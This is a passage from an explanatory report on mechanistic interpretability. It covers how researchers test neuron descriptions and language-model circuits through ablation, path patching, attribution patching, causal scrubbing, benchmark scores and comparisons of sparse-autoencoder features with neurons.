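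Avrahamy and colleagues test single channels differently. A language model writes 40 texts that fit a channel's description and 40 that don't, and the channel passes if the neuron's activation is significantly higher on the first set. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% in a random baseline. This test can catch a description that fits many texts the neuron doesn't respond to. But it compares average activations, much like one of the scores that failed the missing labels test, so the description "poodles in red collars" could pass even if the neuron responds to all poodles. The two tests have opposite weaknesses and would complement each other if applied to the same description. But Avrahamy and colleagues apply this one to single channels and the other to the combined description, so neither result shows that a neuron's full description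 is both broad enough and narrow enough.

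## Testing a circuit by switching parts off

A good description of one neuron does not explain how the parts of a network work together to produce an answer. Researchers could work this out for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 largely from the weights. This is harder in language models, because the strength of an attention head's connection between two tokens changes with the text. The head calculates how much information to take from each earlier token, so it may link "John" to an earlier "John" in one sentence and do almost nothing in the next.

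Another difficulty is that the residual stream lets every attention head and MLP layer influence every later one. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues count about 32,000 such connections in GPT-2 small. The weights show which influences are possible. To find out which ones matter for a particular kind of sentence, researchers mostly ablate or patch parts of the model and measure how the output changes.

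### How GPT-2 small picks a name

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which found a circuit for *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

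They measured performance by the *logit difference*. A logit is the score from which a model calculates a token's probability, and the logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, do roughly this:

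| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Pass on the same position, using the previous token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | The last token | Collect this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
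| Name mover heads | The last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | The last token | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these heads with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes what a head sends directly to one chosen later part, while the other parts still receive the original signal. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. They worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on.

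Wang and colleagues also tested what each class of head does. The three name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When they applied these heads' weights directly to names, the input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So weights still provide some of the evidence, once an intervention has shown which ones to look at.

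Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on a position or a name. They patched these heads with activations from sentences that signalled a different position for the first "John". This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the name and kept the position, the effect was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore mainly pass on a position.

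If the model relies on spotting a repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name, John, 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This result is useful evidence because the prediction could have failed, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

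### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let m be the measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit on its own, M∖C is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal faithfulness is 1, because the circuit alone should do as well as the model. The ideal completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to produce the behaviour.

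An invented model with three parts, P, Q and R, shows why both faithfulness and completeness need to be measured. Its output is 3 if P or Q is active, plus 1 if R is active. With all three active the output is 4, and ablating all three reduces it to 0. The circuit {P, R} also gives 4, so its faithfulness is 4/4 = 1. But the circuit omits Q, which can produce most of the output without P or R. Ablating P and R therefore still leaves an output of 3, and the completeness score is 3/4 = 0.75.

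Ablating P or Q alone doesn't change this model's output, but ablating R alone lowers it from 4 to 3. Someone who ablated one part at a time would conclude that only R matters, although P and Q together supply three quarters of the output. An ablation that changes the output is evidence that the part matters, but a part can matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because another part may make up for its loss.

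GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little, had begun to copy the name. Wang and colleagues added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers. Unlike Q, some of these heads change what they do when the name movers are ablated, so an ablation can alter the mechanism it was meant to reveal. Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

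By their own measure, the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56). This ratio equals the formula above if m(∅) is zero. To calculate m(C), they replaced the other heads' activations with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurred twice, but preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next.

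Wang and colleagues used a stricter test of completeness than the formula. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the model, and required the two to remain similar whichever set they chose. In the invented example, removing P from both leaves the circuit with an output of 1 and the model with 4, which shows that the circuit is missing Q. The IOI circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found some that made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost the whole of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

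To test minimality, they looked for a set of other heads for each head, such that removing the head made a difference once the others had been removed. Every head passed, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. P would pass this test too, because it becomes essential once Q is removed.

Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. A comparison based only on faithfulness would therefore have favored the smaller circuit, even though it was less complete.

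Wang and colleagues also left all the MLP layers running when they measured the 87%, so the figure does not test those layers. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all those after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Single ablations would again have been misleading, and the circuit does not explain what these layers contribute.

### Searching automatically

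Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It works as follows:

1. Collect texts that show the behaviour, and pair each with a corrupted text that does not.
2. Start at the output and choose one incoming connection. Replace what it carries with what it would carry on the corrupted text.
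3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model. If the change is below a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Continue with the remaining connections, working back towards the input.

One test of the ACDC algorithm used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But the results were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted texts, and in one experiment they depended on the order in which the algorithm tried the connections.

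In the invented model, the order in which ACDC tests the parts can determine which one it keeps. If it tries P first, it removes P because Q compensates, and then it has to keep Q. If it tries Q first, it keeps P. Either way, the circuit is faithful but incomplete.

ACDC also has to run the model again for every connection it tests. *Attribution patching* avoids this by estimating the effect of a patch:

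effect ≈ (corrupted activation − original activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the behaviour measure changes when the activation changes slightly. Getting the activations takes two runs of the model. Getting the gradients for every connection takes only one backward pass, the calculation used to find gradients in training. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) kept the connections with the largest estimated effects and recovered published circuits better than ACDC did overall.

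On a small model, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching. The neuron from the start of this report, D = ReLU(2E − 3W − 0.5), shows how they can fail. With E = 1.5 and W = 1, D outputs 0. Replacing W with 0 would raise D to 2.5. But a slight change in W leaves D at 0, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect.

A common improvement, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. At W = 0.9 the gradient is 0, and at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 it is −3. The average is −2.4, which gives an estimated effect of 2.4, close to the true 2.5. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction to the estimate.

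### Causal scrubbing

Knowing that a connection matters does not establish what it carries. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test claims about both. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down which parts matter and what information each one carries.
2. Replace each part's activation with its activation on another input that agrees on that information. If a part supposedly does not matter, use any input.
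3. Check whether the model still behaves as before.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a head carries only the position of the first "John". Replacing its activation with one from a sentence about Susan and Peter should then leave performance unchanged, provided the repeated name first occurs in the same place. If performance collapses, the head was carrying something else that the model needs. A good score does not prove the hypothesis, since the original and replacement activations may differ in ways this task does not reveal.

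The full version treats every path from input to output separately, so a head can receive a different replacement on each path. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, consider this rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of twelve heads or skip them all. Over twelve layers that makes 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, even without counting the MLP layers.

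### Small choices that change the score

Miller and colleagues also rescored the IOI circuit, changing one detail of the method at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness substantially. Using activations from a single corrupted sentence instead of an average tended to lower it, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The method that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit gave a score above 100%, which means that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did.

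A circuit's score even depends on whether you average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower result for their circuit.

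The averages also hide large differences between sentences. The IOI circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers are weak evidence, because percentages can easily become extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The wide spread among ordinary sentences is more worrying, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and make the average look good.

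The choice of replacement value partly determines what the experiment tests, though neither of the two common choices is wrong. If researchers replace activations with zero, the circuit has to include the parts that recognise that a name should come next. If they use an average over similar sentences, the average already supplies that information, and the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues confirmed that the choice matters, using tiny models compiled from known programs. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the right circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the standard of comparison assumed the same kind of ablation as the search.

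The objection is therefore less damaging than the range of scores suggests. A faithfulness of 87% can still be informative if it is reported with the ablation, the data and the measure that produced it. But Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so readers could not safely compare their scores.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch a single direction, changing the activation only along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can have the intended effect even if the model does not normally use the direction.

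Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so h₃ alone appears to determine the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value for 5 along the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, the sum of h₁ and h₂ has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

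The patch makes the network behave as if its input were 5 without changing h₃. The two inputs produce different values of h₁, and the patch turns that difference into activity in h₂, which is normally dormant. A researcher who looked only at the output would think that the direction through h₁ and h₂ carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using sentences with the two names in the opposite order. Patching all the neurons of one MLP layer increased the logit difference by 8%, but patching along a single direction in the same layer, found by optimisation, reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, where the circuit predicts a signal about position, passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

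In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct direction. The output does not change if h₃ rises by 2 while h₂ falls by 1, so part of the h₃ direction also has no effect on the output. After removing that part, patching in the value for 5 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so h₃ fails the check it was supposed to pass. Wu and colleagues regard such effects as an ordinary part of how networks spread information over several units.

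They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one can contribute a lot without reversing the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right about the toy network, where Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the directions artificial. The result for GPT-2 is harder to dismiss. If the MLP layer normally passed the positions of the names to later layers, patching the whole layer should have had some effect in the expected direction. Two signals within the layer could cancel exactly and hide the effect, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely to happen in layer after layer. A successful patch along a direction shows that the direction can control the output, but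 showing that the model normally uses it requires other evidence, such as a patch of the whole component or an independent account of the surrounding circuit.

### Which circuits pass a statistical test?

A faithfulness score of 87% does not come with a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict tests:

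- *Equivalence*: on different inputs, the circuit should beat the full model about as often as the model beats the circuit, within ten percentage points of half the time.
- *Independence*: with the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

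They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two belong to tiny models compiled from programs, so their correct circuits are known. The induction and docstring circuits come from small models. The induction circuit completes repeated sequences, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits come from GPT-2 small.

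| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very demanding because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model, regardless of the margin. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every input would fail. Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes whenever the test detects no relationship, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test misses a real relationship.

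The IOI circuit failed on minimality even though Wang and colleagues found that every head mattered. Both results can be right, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested each head after removing a chosen set of other heads, while Shi and colleagues tested connections with the rest of the circuit in place. In the invented model, P would fail this second test as part of {P, Q, R}, because Q makes up for its removal. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these connections are probably unnecessary, but others may be backups.

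Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But when they replaced activations with those from corrupted sentences, ablating either circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

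### The standard in 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so that new methods would no longer each be scored in their own way. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits, with a fixed corrupted input for each text and the logit difference as the measure. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The largest of the four main models is Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark also includes a small model with a planted circuit.

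A method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and calculates two scores from the curve. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. If faithfulness were 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, the CPR would be 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but the CMD would be 0.5 instead of 0. CPR is more useful for finding parts that help with a task, and CMD for finding everything that affects it, including parts like the negative name movers.

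These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The last row uses the version that takes gradients at several points between the original and the corrupted input. This version did best on average across the benchmark, though not on every task, and it is fast enough for the larger models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes the same progression from activation patching to attribution patching to integrated gradients.

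Exact patching did badly on Qwen-2.5, even though attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest they used too few examples because the method is so slow, but they also point out that it measures each connection separately. In the invented model, P and Q therefore each score zero, so a ranking could drop both and keep only R, with a faithfulness of 0.25. The version that changes the whole input step by step weakens P and Q together, which may be one reason it does better.

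*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well in the benchmark's 2025 competition. The IOI task has also remained popular outside the benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on GPT-2 small again, partly because so much earlier work is available for comparison.

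The benchmark makes comparisons between methods much fairer, but its scores depend very little on how well very small circuits perform. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range used to calculate the area. A method could therefore score about 0.02 on CMD even if every circuit below 2% of the model's size failed completely. The Greater-Than circuit that ACDC found has about 0.2% of the connections in GPT-2 small, and people can hope to understand only circuits of roughly that size.

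Neither score measures completeness. The circuit {P, R} would rank above {P, Q, R} because it is just as faithful and has fewer parts. A method that leaves out every backup can therefore rank first, although Wang and colleagues had shown with the backup name movers that a faithful circuit can omit parts the model can use.

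## Whether the neuron is the right unit

Researchers must decide what counts as a part before they can score any circuit. The parts are attention heads in the IOI circuit and neurons in the curve circuit, but they could also be features from a sparse autoencoder or small groups of neurons. The choice affects the result, because a behaviour that needs thousands of parts under one division may need only a few dozen under another.

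Four questions help in judging a candidate unit:

- Can people describe what each unit does?
- Do a few units suffice for a behaviour?
- Do the units together account for the whole computation, or is something left over?
- Do the same units appear again if someone repeats the training?

For several years, many researchers thought neurons in language models did badly on the first two. Work from 2026 has substantially changed the answer to the second and reopened the debate about the first.

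### Why researchers turned to learned features

The case against neurons starts from polysemanticity, which makes a neuron hard to describe briefly. Bricken and colleagues tested this on their one-layer language model. A rater scored neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from 0 to 14 without knowing which was which. A high score required a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted both the text that activates the unit and the tokens the unit makes more likely. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about that neuron.

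Because the ratings were blind, a preference for features is unlikely to explain the gap. But the dictionary had 4,096 features and the model had only 512 neurons, so each feature could cover a narrower range of text than a neuron, which makes it easier to describe. SAEs trained on random networks also produce describable features, so a good description doesn't prove that the network learned the feature. The ratings resolve only the first of the four questions, and only for one small model.

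### What a learned dictionary costs

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of learned features. The most basic is reconstruction error, since an SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. For the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the approximation accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% could be missing. The model still uses the missing part, so researchers who build circuits from SAE features often add an *error node* to hold it. A circuit can then be faithful partly because of a component that nobody can describe. Neurons don't have this problem, because an MLP layer's neurons together determine exactly what the layer adds to the residual stream.

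*Feature splitting* means that a larger dictionary divides one item into several. A small dictionary might have one item for dogs where a larger one has separate items for poodles, terriers and hounds. Neither is wrong, but the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and the number of features depends partly on that choice.

*Absorption* is more troublesome, because it makes an accurate-looking description false in particular cases. Suppose an SAE's dictionary has one item for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", with perpendicular directions of length 1. If both have strength 1 on "lion", the penalty on the total of the strengths is 2. If the "lion" item instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could give exactly the same approximation alone, with strength √2 (about 1.41) and therefore a lower penalty. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which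 the "starts with L" item is inactive on "lion". Someone who studied only the texts that activate the "starts with L" item would have no reason to suspect this exception.

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random values from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from the same model, changing only those values. Dictionaries of about 131,000 items, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. SAEs that used a ReLU and a penalty on total activation strength were more stable than a newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest items. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

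The 70% of features without a match in the other dictionary could still be real. If a layer contained N real, equally findable features and each dictionary picked 131,000 of them at random, the expected overlap would be 131,000/N, so a 30% overlap would imply about 437,000 features. But the two runs could also have divided the same activity into features differently, and the overlap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, an SAE feature that someone describes may not appear in another run on the same model.

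### Circuits made of learned features

The most ambitious circuits of this kind are *attribution graphs*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works as follows:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like an SAE it has a large dictionary of which only a few items are active at once, but it imitates what the MLP layers compute. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones.
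2. Choose one prompt and substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers. Add error nodes so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in the original model. The effect of one feature on another is then a plain product of an activation and a weight.
4. Discard the features and connections that contribute little to the answer, and group the rest by hand under labels.

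The researchers then check the graph by changing the features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates features for Texas and then features that favour "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, but the figure is still useful because few articles on circuits report how often the method fails. Without the error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoder gave the same next token as the model it imitated only about half the time, so a good deal of the computation lies outside the features. The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed,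 so they don't show why a head attended to "Dallas".

### Where to measure a neuron

Arora and colleagues think that earlier circuit studies were unfair to neurons when comparing them with learned features, because the studies used the outputs of MLP layers as the baseline instead of the activations of individual neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP layer has 14,336 neurons. The layer multiplies their activations by a matrix called the *down-projection* to produce the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Each of these outputs is a mixture of all the neurons.

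A layer with two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and two outputs shows what goes wrong:

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂

If only the first neuron fires, with an activation of 1, both outputs equal 1, so one active neuron looks like two active units. In a real layer, a single neuron can alter thousands of outputs, so even a behaviour that depends on one neuron will seem to depend on almost all the outputs. Arora and colleagues add that there is reason to expect features to be separate before the mixing, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron individually, whereas nothing distinguishes one output from another.

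They tested this on subject-verb agreement, such as whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons for each type of sentence and 40 others to score the circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. Measuring before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features still needed somewhat fewer units than circuits of neurons.

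A different way of estimating each neuron's effect, called RelP, closed that gap. The neurons in Llama use a smooth relative of ReLU,

SiLU(x) = x × σ(x)

where σ(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = −1.28 the curve is at its lowest point, so its gradient is zero, and attribution from the plain gradient would treat that input as having no influence. RelP holds σ(x) at its current value, about 0.218, and treats the function as a straight line with that slope. The estimate becomes −1.28 × 0.218, or about −0.28, which is the neuron's true output. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the integrated gradients in this experiment. Because the final scores come from the unmodified model, a crude approximation could have led to a worse choice of neurons but not to a falsely good score.

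With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is strong evidence that few neurons can suffice for a simple grammatical behaviour. The circuit is less compact when connections are counted too. To get above 80% faithfulness starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read in a diagram. The circuits also don't explain the attention heads.

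Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons for one question and chose 23 whose descriptions, generated by Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model with a different kind of unit. Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way, but doing the same to the "state" group did not change the top answer. Changing one neuron in a group for naming capitals was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

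The interventions are good evidence that these neurons do what their descriptions claim. The match between the two sets of categories is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found when picking 23 neurons out of 257. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons

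Both of these studies start from tasks that people chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, started from ordinary text and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt they scored every neuron at the last token by

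|activation × gradient|

where the gradient is that of the logarithm of the probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together.

Neurons that make the list on many prompts will often appear together by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Suppose two neurons each make the list on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together about 1,000 times, give or take 32. The method keeps a pair only if its count is at least eight such margins above the expected count, or about 1,250 in this example. An algorithm then divides the resulting network of pairs into *communities*, groups whose members are closely linked. The researchers ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

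They tested each community on new prompts by comparing the model's predictions before and after an ablation. Their measure was the *KL divergence*,

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the original probability of each token and q is its probability after the ablation. D is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and the ablation halves its probability, D is log 2, or about 0.69. A community explains a prompt in a given set of layers if it passes three tests:

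- Removing the community from those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Removing the community and the other neurons together gives at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter for this prompt.

The last two tests spare a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

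At least one community passed in at least one layer for 10.3% of the new prompts. The share falls to 8.7% if a single community has to pass in four or more layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve or more. The model has 32 layers, and all the attention heads and the MLP neurons in the other layers keep running, so a passing community may explain only a small part of the model's computation on a prompt.

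With thousands of communities to try, some will pass the tests by luck. Shilov and colleagues measured this by shuffling neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers, and rerunning the tests. In a comparison based on one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.91% and the real ones 9.94%. So the grouping accounts for most of the coverage, but shuffled communities pass often enough that a single pass is weak evidence about a particular community. The researchers also had a language model label the communities from one of the six settings. It labeled about 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other", another 20% as suppressing a particular token, and fewer than 4% as doing retrieval or computation.

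The best-studied community, six neurons in six different layers, makes the next word start with a vowel after "an". It passed all the tests on more than 20,000 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". The researchers also checked the reverse on 8,000 prompts chosen only because they ended in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. Removing six random neurons did almost nothing, but this is a weak comparison because most neurons have little effect on any given prompt.

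The researchers then switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers and tried all 64 combinations of the six, on 100 prompts that had passed the tests:

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

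The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. As with P and Q in the invented model, removing one neuron at a time would make it seem that none of them matters. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

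Such results don't clearly favour the neuron as the unit. If six neurons can stand in for one another, no single one is necessary, and it is more natural to describe the group. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities of neurons may repeatedly reinforce one or two directions shared across layers. In that case, a direction would describe the computation better, even though the neurons would be a convenient way to find it.

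### How many neurons have one job?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve detectors and is now at Goodfire, makes the broadest claim about single neurons. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In a preliminary check of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

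Cammarata thinks that much of what looks like unrelated meanings in a neuron is what he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before. Superposition would combine meanings in one neuron because they rarely occur together, not because one led to another.

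He also withdraws two examples from *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote. One is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that both have a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The other example is the car neuron whose signal spreads over dog neurons, supposedly through superposition. Cammarata says that no later neuron recovers the car signal from this combination, and that he knows of no other circuit like it.

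If Cammarata is right about the V shape, one of the best-known examples of polysemanticity was a neuron that had been poorly described. But "V shapes" could also be too broad, like "dog" for the poodle neuron. The kind of drawings that worked for curve detectors would help here. A real V-shape detector should respond to plain drawn angles, and respond less as they become rounder. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata later revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This is a more modest claim than saying that the neuron detects V shapes instead of cats and cars.

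The figures for language models are hard to interpret because the rule for counting isn't fixed. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on where he sets the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what he counts as one meaning. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic. Having a second group of raters apply a written rule could show how much of the disagreement is about definitions.

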